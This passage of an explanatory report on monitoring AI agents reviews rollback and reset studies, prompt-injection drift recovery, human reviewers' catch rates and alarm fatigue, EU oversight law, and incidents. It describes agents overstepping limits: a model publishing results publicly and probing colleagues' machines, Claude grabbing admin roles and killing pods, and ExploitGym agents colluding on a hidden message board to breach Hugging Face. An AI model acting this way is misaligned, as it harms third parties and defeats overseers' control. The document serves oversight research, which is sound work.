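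In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used simulated robot arms to compare the harm and benefit of resets, treating a reset as ten times as burdensome as a typical successful attempt. Under their main conditions, even an ideal monitor that spotted every failure immediately could reset only 2.0 to 3.3% of good runs before resets did more harm than good. The limit for one real monitor was 1.0%, but it reset 7.3%.

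Under those conditions, none of the real monitors was shown to have a lower penalty than never intervening, where the penalty counted only time and resets. One monitor was shown to do better than never intervening in three of six tests with weakened robots that failed more often. Triggering a short recovery movement instead of a reset cut the monitors' excess penalty by a factor of 3 to 13. Many more false alarms would be acceptable if a failing robot could injure someone, because the penalty did not account for injuries.

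### What a step rollback can undo

In a simulator or an isolated workspace, a step rollback can restore a saved copy, as Caper does. In the outside world, the software may be able to delete the agent's memory of an action but not undo the action. The agent may then repeat it, as it may after a reset.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on what the agent knows. An agent that deletes a music playlist can rebuild it only if it still has the list of songs. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as irreversible if the agent cannot restore the earlier state with the information it has at the time of recovery.

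Choosing the better of two finished runs doesn't undo what the agent did in the other. An agent that pays suppliers will pay them twice over two runs, and discarding one record afterwards doesn't return the money. If each run has a 0.5% chance of publishing something confidential, running the task twice nearly doubles the risk. The method is safe only if both runs work on isolated copies and the operator applies just one result.

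### AgentTether

Some systems report much larger gains than the critic achieved. One of them comes from researchers at Nankai University, Tsinghua University and Microsoft. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, describe a system that waits for a run to fail before it does anything:

1. It records the first run without interfering. If the run fails, software maps which steps depended on which earlier results, and an analyst model uses the map to identify the decision that went wrong.
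2. The agent attempts the task again with written guidance based on this diagnosis. A memory keeps track of which faults earlier attempts have fixed.
3. During the new attempt, a monitor looks for repeated calls, departures from the goal and corrections that the agent hasn't made yet. It can add a note to a tool's result, or send the agent back to work when it is about to reply.

The monitor is stricter about riskier actions. It scores how far each action is from the goal in meaning, with a limit of 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.50 for most others and 0.55 for gathering information. A deletion that scored 0.40 could lead to an interruption, while a search with the same score would not. The monitor also leaves a gap between interruptions and sends at most three checkpoint reminders per run, with none until the agent has taken five steps. It stops intervening once the agent has made all the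 expected corrections.

The main test used Qwen3.7-max on 261 simulated customer-service tasks. The first attempt failed on 123 of them, including 83 in banking. Each method then had up to three more attempts.

| Method | Failed tasks repaired (123) | Banking tasks repaired (83) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 43.1% | 26.5% |
| Retry with the evaluator's verdict | 39.0% | 20.5% |
| Retry with the agent's own reflections | 44.7% | 26.5% |
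| AgentTether's guidance only | 60.2% | 47.0% |
| Guidance and interruptions | 69.1% | 59.0% |

Plain retries repaired more than two fifths of the failures, so a comparison without them can mislead. AgentTether did much better than plain retries, and it also did better in a separate test with GPT-5.4 on banking tasks.

Zhao and colleagues tested AgentTether only on tasks that had already failed, so they did not measure disruption for the system as a whole. In principle there should be little, since AgentTether leaves successful first runs alone, but this requires knowing which runs succeeded. The benchmark provides that information, while a real operator would have to rely on a monitor that makes mistakes. A failed run at a real bank may also have moved money before the repair begins.

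The paper reports that, compared with guidance alone, the interruptions rescued 16 of the 49 tasks that guidance had failed to repair (33%) and spoiled 5 of the 74 that it had repaired (7%). These rates give a break-even failure rate of about 17%, compared with 82% in the household pilot. Chance variation affects these rates as well, but the difference is large.

A likely reason is that the monitor had a diagnosis of the earlier failure and could specify what to correct, whereas the critic could only flag that something might be wrong. The agents also needed the follow-up. In 173 attempts with guidance alone, the share that had broken no instructions fell to 71% by the fifth tool call and below half by the thirteenth.

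Too many interruptions may do harm. The three banking runs that interruptions spoiled averaged 29.3 interruptions, compared with 11.3 for the 13 they rescued. Zhao and colleagues think that repeated warnings around a necessary action made the agent change its plan instead of taking that action. It is also possible that those runs received more warnings because they were already going badly.

### Graph-based drift recovery

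The system by El Hamraoui and colleagues, from the French engineering company Assystem, decides between a rollback and a human. A detector first supplies the step at which drift may have begun. A small model then works backwards from that step:

1. It judges whether the step fits the task.
2. If not, it lists everything that the step successfully changed, such as messages sent or records deleted.
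3. It names the applications involved, so that software can fetch their documentation.
4. It sorts the changes into reversible and irreversible ones.
5. After several acceptable steps in a row, it stops and decides what to do.

If the drifted steps only read information, the framework removes them from the agent's message history and lets the agent continue from the last good step. If the steps changed anything, the framework sends a report to a person. It doesn't yet reverse any changes itself.

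The researchers inserted a malicious instruction into the agent's history on 40 tasks involving simulated apps. The GPT-4o agent completed 35.3% of the tasks normally and none after the attack. When the researchers added a 2-billion-parameter model they had trained for recovery, the agent completed 27.5%. The same model without that training recovered none of the tasks. With GPT-4o in the recovery role, the agent completed 32.5%.

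In a harder version, the malicious text stayed where the agent would find it again after the rollback, so the recovery model also had to write a warning. GPT-4o completed 35.0% of the tasks, compared with 42.5% without an attack. The weaker GPT-4o-mini completed 7.5%, compared with 20.0% without an attack, because it often failed to use the warning.

This experiment could not have detected disruption because every run failed without recovery, so $p = 1$ and the term $(1-p)d$ is zero. The researchers never ran the system on sessions that had not drifted, and they supplied the suspected starting point of the drift. They didn't report how often the model called a person unnecessarily, and they didn't test drift that changed anything from start to finish.

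In ordinary use, disrupting sessions that have not drifted could easily cancel the benefit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions drift and the system rescues 27.5% of them, or about 14. If 35.3% of the other 950 would succeed without interruption, or about 335, the gain disappears if false alarms spoil 14 of those, or about 4%.

### What a pilot has to measure

A useful pilot would run each task once with interruptions and twice without, so that the operator can subtract the effect of chance. It should use the operator's own agent and tasks. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a study of nine benchmarks and four models, found that the same feedback could repair a failure on one benchmark and none on another. Statistical guarantees about the monitor cannot replace the pilot. *Learn then Bet* (2026) offers such guarantees for false interventions but notes that an intervention's effect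 on the rest of the run depends on the application.

A pilot of 50 tasks is enough to reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but little else. If an agent fails 5% of the time, the pilot will produce two or three failures, which is too few to estimate a recovery rate. If 5 runs in 1,000 would cause serious harm, the pilot will most likely include none of them. The operator would have to estimate $h$ from past incidents and $a$ from staged incidents.

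## How well do human reviewers catch what a monitor flags?

People miss most of the dangerous commands when they have to approve every action. They probably do better when an alarm flags where to look, but nobody seems to have measured how much better. The largest study covers routine approval, and the company that ran it sells the alternative to it. Smaller experiments suggest that people look harder after a visible failure, though perhaps only briefly, and often check the wrong thing.

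### Who reviews, and when

The reviewer may be the user, someone on the operator's staff, or someone at the company that developed the model. These reviewers differ in how much time and what information they have.

| Reviewer | Usually sees | Often lacks | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The request and the proposed action | Knowledge of what the command does | Seconds |
| Operator's staff | Logs from many users, company policy | Knowledge of what this user meant | Minutes during a pause, hours or days otherwise |
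| Developer's staff | Patterns across many operators | Permission to read most sessions | Days or weeks |

The user who wrote the Slack-only rule would recognise an upload to GitHub as a breach if they read the prompt. The operator's security team might see only a routine upload to a well-known site. The developer's staff could find out that the model does this to many customers, but probably too late to help this one.

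Human review can prevent harm if a person approves each action beforehand or if an alarm pauses the system before it acts. Reviewing logs later can only limit the damage or prevent a repeat. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "notification rather than control" for agents that ask for approval after doing something irreversible. Reviewers also need more options than yes and no, such as changing the plan or revoking the agent's credentials.

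The usual advice is to match the form of review to the possible damage. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk web navigation, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by looking only at its final output, so they need to supervise it as it works. That may be right, but this kind of supervision takes a lot of attention.

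### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published its study in August 2026, in the post announcing that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, though approving it had no effect.

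The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's published counts are enough to fill in the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a backup to the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed (5%), so using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

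Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless prompts stop reading them. But Anthropic does not say how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether the vendor randomised when the command appeared. Testers who got that far may have been people who click quickly.

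The study has some other limits. The testers were not working in their own codebases and had nothing to lose, so a developer with access to a real customer database might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are under evaluation usually take more care than normal. Anthropic did not report how many harmless prompts the testers or the classifier refused, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. (Its false-alarm rate on Anthropic's own traffic was low.)

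The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas real overreach often looks like a reasonable step in the task. When Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, it missed far more than 11%. People might also do worse on such cases, or they might do better because a user knows what they meant by "my job".

None of this is likely to explain away a gap of 75 percentage points. The 13.6% itself is much less certain to apply elsewhere.

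### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading. The figure is weak evidence for that, because if 1 action in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who refused only the bad ones would approve 99.9%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and users have more reasons to dislike a plan than to dislike a command that lists files.

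Asking people for fewer and larger decisions would still be sensible, but they can't tell from a plan whether the agent will drift later. They could approve the coding agent's plan to "test the changes and report on Slack", and the agent could still try to post on GitHub after 300 steps.

Many actions never reach a person, so a reviewer's skill makes no difference to them. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off.

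Experienced users seem to keep supervising, but in a different way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Choosing when to interrupt may be a better use of attention than answering every prompt, although the finding doesn't show whether these users interrupt at the right moments.

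### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

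Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may differ in their work, skill and caution. Comparing only flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 6 of which involve serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%.

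This could happen if auto mode's sessions gave the systems more minor things to flag. They might, because Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the earlier default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions flagged in each mode, which would show whether this happened, or any check of the model's ratings against a person's. The comparison is some reassurance that auto mode isn't much worse than manual approval, but it isn't good evidence that auto mode halves serious harm.

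### What changes after an alarm

Reviewers should find it easier to catch problems after an alarm than during routine approval, because they review less often and a much larger share of the cases are real problems. In the earlier example, where 1 action in 1,000 was bad, 17% of the alarms were real, so a reviewer would see a real problem in about one case in six rather than one in a thousand. The alarm also gives the reviewer a reason to be suspicious, which Anthropic's testers did not have.

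But a reviewer who sees only flagged actions can only lower the share of bad actions stopped, in return for releasing good actions flagged by mistake. In the same example, the monitor flags 83 of 100 bad actions and about 400 good ones.

| What happens after an alarm | Bad actions stopped, of 100 | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | 83 | 400 |
| Careful reviewer (stops 80% of bad and 10% of good) | 66 | 40 |
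| Reviewer who stops 13.6% of bad and 3% of good | 11 | 12 |

The last row combines the testers' catch rate with the 3% of prompts that Claude Code's users refuse, to illustrate a reviewer who barely reads. That reviewer would cancel almost all of the monitor's benefit. Even the careful reviewer lets 17 bad actions through while releasing 360 good ones, which is a net harm if one bad action does more damage than about 20 mistaken blocks.

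It therefore matters who decides whether a paused session resumes. OpenAI's pausing monitor lets the user resume after a false alarm, so the decision falls to the person who knows the task best but also most wants it finished. An operator could let users resume after minor alarms and send serious ones to someone else.

There is little direct evidence on how well people judge alarms about agents. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most writing on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. In the closest experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment described the fault. In the rest, it had a defect that the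 supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code.

Participants readily found the fault when the tests failed and a comment explained why. Later tasks tested whether this made them more careful. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

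Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that vigilance fades after a single success, which would be a problem for reviewers, who see several false alarms for every real one. However, the 1 in 11 figure comes from only six people. It is also far below the 39% fix rate for silent defects that came before the visible failure, and fading vigilance should only return people to their usual level. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

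### What reviewers miss when they do look

Most participants in this experiment checked the agent's work. The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 usable attempts at tasks with a silent defect.

| Stage reached | Attempts, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk that followed from the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
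| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more attempts succeeded by other routes, for a total of 28 (39%). In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

The largest drop-off was between reviewers checking something and checking something relevant, and a good alarm could help most at that step. If the alarm reads only "unusual behaviour", the reviewer has to work out what to look for. An alarm that reads "the agent is about to upload results to a public site, and its instructions allow only Slack" also gives the reviewer the evidence.

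Reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the attempts where they missed the defect. Time was a better guide, as successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average and failed ones took 5.8. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

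Feedback may help. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to check, but their checks were better aimed. Some of the gain probably came from practice, and some from a suspicion that the tasks contained traps. (These were also coding mistakes, not unauthorised actions, and one participant said that the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort.)

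A clearer display doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research interface for an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, one participant's agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket in the browser showed only two items.

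The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. The rise in misplaced confidence is still worrying, because operators will be tempted to judge a review interface by review speed.

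Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier so that they can't sway its decisions. Human reviewers might similarly benefit from a screen that shows the action and its effects first, and the agent's reasons only on request. Several developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that they already skip or give up on an agent's displayed reasoning because there is too much of it.

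### Automation bias

A monitor's output can mislead a reviewer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, and researchers first studied it in aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, repeats a standard distinction between omission errors, in which people fail to notice a problem because the system didn't detect it, and commission errors, in which they wrongly follow the system's advice. A reviewer makes an omission error by assuming that every unflagged session is fine, and a commission error by ending a good session because the monitor flagged it.

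The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
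|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the best group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The AI product was fictional, and the study began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, so the figures may not apply in a real clinic.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong advice less on average but still accepted half of it. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little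 on AI, so the bias is not universal. A broader review of 106 experiments, cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether a reviewer trusts a monitor too much probably depends on how often its past alarms were correct. Someone who has seen ten correct alarms in a row may not check the eleventh. If only 17% of alarms are real, the reviewer is more likely to trust the monitor too little.

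### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue means responding less to alarms after exposure to too many of them. Most of the evidence comes from intensive care. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a figure of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, or about 40 an hour. Estimates of how many are useful vary widely. The paper cites one study in which 15.3% of alarms were false and another in which only 16.9% correctly identified a change in the patient or a fault in a machine.

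Nurses respond much as Claude Code's users do. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, a survey in Makkah, reports that nurses in units with frequent false alarms often disable alarms and lose confidence in them. A meta-analysis, *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout. That figure comes from only a few studies and doesn't show which causes the other, since exhausted nurses may also find alarms harder to bear.

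There is some evidence that better settings help. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes a study in which alarm fatigue fell after nurses learned to manage alarms, including by adjusting them to individual patients. It also notes that nurses often keep the default settings. An operator makes a similar mistake by using the same threshold for an agent that drafts meeting notes and one that manages servers.

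### How much review can an operator afford?

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 sessions a day, its monitor flags 2% of them, and each review takes six minutes:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 6 \text{ minutes} = 1{,}200 \text{ minutes} = 20 \text{ hours}$$

If each reviewer can spend five hours a day on this work, the operator needs four reviewers every day, which means about six on staff to cover weekends. Six minutes may be too short for a careful review. If each one took the 10.8 minutes that successful participants spent on their coding tasks, the same alarms would take 36 hours to review.

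When sessions pause until someone has looked at them, the operator also has to consider waiting time. Let $S$ be the length of a review and $\rho$ the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With one reviewer on duty around the clock, alarms that arrive at random and reviews of equal length, the average wait before a review starts is

$$W = \frac{\rho S}{2(1-\rho)}$$

| Sessions flagged | Review work per day | Average wait |
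|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 hours | 2 minutes |
| 2% | 20 hours | 15 minutes |
| 2.3% | 23 hours | 69 minutes |
| 2.4% or more | 24 hours or more | Grows without limit |

A small increase in false alarms can therefore cause very long delays. Real waits would be longer than these because most alarms would arrive during working hours.

Reviewing the most serious flagged sessions first greatly shortens their wait. If 40 of the 200 flagged sessions are potentially serious and reviewers start with those, their average wait falls from 15 minutes to 3, while the average for the other 160 rises only to 18.

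Prioritising matters even more when the operator can't review everything. Suppose it has eight hours a day for review, 10 of the 200 flagged sessions involve serious harm, and 9 of those 10 rank in the top 40 by severity score.

| Approach | Sessions reviewed | Minutes each | Hours | Serious cases seen, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 200 | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| Review in order of arrival | 80 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
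| Review the most severe | 40 | 12 | 8 | 9 |

With the last approach, reviewers examine more than twice as many serious cases as with the second in the same number of hours, and spend twice as long on each. The other 160 sessions get no human review, so they need an automatic response that does little harm when it is wrong, such as a reminder or a log entry. The operator should also have someone review a random sample of these sessions, because otherwise a type of harm wrongly scored as minor would go unnoticed indefinitely.

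A severity score should reflect what the agent could do as well as how strange its behaviour looks. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deleting data and sending communications as irreversible, and treats scheduling and summarising as low-stakes. By that standard, the attempt to post on GitHub belongs near the top of the queue even if the monitor rates it only moderately suspicious.

Adding reviewers may not help if they can't judge the cases. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose AI agent takes on new clients. A reviewer must decide whether a flagged decision was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of banking rules. They also report that 71% of staff in security operations centres, who sort through thousands of alerts a day, experience burnout.

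An operator can test its own reviewers much as Anthropic tested its hired ones, by adding staged cases to the queue and counting how many they stop. The operator should include some harmless cases, since otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by stopping everything. A few staged cases give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, but that is enough to tell a working review process from one that catches 13.6%.

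### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit decisions. A coding agent like the one in the running example would probably not count. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

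- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. Under the amending regulation of July 8, 2026, Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

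The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch about 25%, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

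Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, time per review or number of staff. A company could give reviewers a stop button and train them about automation bias, and they might still miss most of what goes wrong. It would then be hard to call the oversight effective, but it is unclear how strictly regulators will interpret "effective", and the Commission has yet to issue guidelines on applying these requirements.

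The demand for a safe state may prove harder for agents than the stop button itself, as the half-renamed function shows.

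## Have these interventions prevented harm in real deployments?

Interventions have almost certainly prevented some harm in real use, but there is no good estimate of how much. The best examples are single actions that a company says its software blocked in time. In the most serious incident so far, an OpenAI security alarm went off two weeks before the attack, but staff investigated and let the agents continue. Most of these accounts come from the companies whose systems misbehaved.

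### OpenAI's long-running model

The internal model that posted its results publicly was more persistent than earlier models, and OpenAI says it often kept trying after it reached a limit in its environment. OpenAI says it found the model's failures because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. It doesn't say what first drew attention to each failure or how long that took. Six later record-setting entries in the contest cite the public post.

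OpenAI then paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which had been a weakness of its models. After that, it restored limited access with the trajectory monitor in place.

The main evidence that this worked comes from replaying earlier failures, but OpenAI gives neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate for these replays. The model also doesn't always repeat the same bad action, and OpenAI could only imperfectly rebuild the original environments, so some of the improvement may be luck. In one case that the safeguards missed, the model explored other machines under its owner's name and tried and failed to reach other employees' machines. OpenAI rated this as low severity, but a stricter judge might have rated it higher.

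OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it began to restore access. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of sessions, which OpenAI doesn't give. If $n$ independent sessions pass without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (the top of the 95% confidence interval). After 300 sessions without a failure, for instance, the rate could still be about 1 in 100. The claim also covers only circumvention that someone noticed.

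Even if failures did become rarer, the retraining and the monitor arrived together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The monitor must also have stopped some acceptable work, since OpenAI calls the first version of its safeguards "deliberately conservative" and has kept tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

The pause is easier to judge because the model couldn't publish anything while nobody could use it. But OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause lasted or what work it delayed.

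### Three actions that auto mode blocked

In August 2026, Anthropic described three actions by Claude that auto mode had stopped inside the company:

- Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do next.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.
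- An employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch.

In each case, Claude then found a safer route or checked with the user. The classifier acted before any harm occurred, so there was no detection delay and nothing to undo. The first case closely resembles the public post by OpenAI's model, except that the report was never made public.

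These are anecdotes chosen by the company that sells the product. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless actions the classifier blocked over the same period, or how many harmful ones it missed. It is also unclear whether the first and third cases were drift, because Anthropic doesn't describe how Claude behaved earlier in those sessions. But the usual alternative to auto mode is a permission prompt, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so the classifier probably made a difference.

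### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Although the agents were being tested rather than working for customers, the break-in had a real victim, and it is the best-documented case of how people respond to alarms about agents.

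Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on the investigation.

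According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13 and downloaded four private code repositories. The behaviour had built up over weeks. During one of the training runs that produced the main model involved, the model probed the surrounding infrastructure increasingly often, and training sometimes rewarded this.

Alarms did go off, and people did see them:

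| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used a message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert were unaware of the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | On-call staff, who traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board | They advised that the run didn't need to stop |
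| July 5 | A monitoring alert followed the failure of a shared server that the agents had overloaded | Incident responders, who found that agents had gained administrator control | They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Incident responders | They began to stop the runs at 17:37 UTC |

On June 27, the tool detected real misbehaviour and the on-call staff traced it to the right source, but they underestimated how serious it was. This may be because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, which makes it harder to recognise when they have gone too far.

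The response to the July 5 alert included a reset. Rebuilding the server erased the agents' message board but did not remove their reasons for writing on it. By July 8 they had made a new one and regained access to the internet.

OpenAI's timeline lists no alarm during the attack. The company had monitors that read models' chain of thought (their written reasoning) in many training runs and most internal coding, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they did not run on these evaluations.

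The attack ended without any action by OpenAI. Many of the agents' runs stopped around the start of July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20, nine days after the attack began. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files.

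The July 19 alert concerned a separate intrusion, this time into OpenAI's own systems. The first shutdowns came more than five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a host machine.

Withdrawing the model took longer still. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models had been shut down, but on July 29 they found and stopped another version. An operator who may need to withdraw a model quickly should keep a complete list of where it is running.

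Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In the report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

OpenAI is the only source for who saw which alarm. METR's work did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its investigation, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The account is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more believable, but OpenAI could still have left things out.

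### Would the new safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail, and it says it used hindsight to improve the monitor for its retrospective reviews. A test on known bad runs also can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms in good ones.

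An earlier alert might not have been enough, since the one on June 27 came two weeks before the attack. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the staff on call on June 27 would probably have had to stop the run, because they knew the alarm was real. On July 19, a pause even an hour after the alert would have come before the agents read the secrets.

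The new rule will also stop acceptable work more often, because staff must now pause when they are unsure. OpenAI has not said how often this happens.

In what it calls preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the standard instructions and software from its coding product cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. That is a large effect for a simple change. But if the same reduction applied to the 1,200 agents on the message board, about a dozen would still have taken part, and a single agent was enough to start the main board.

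Changing the tasks might have helped as well. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

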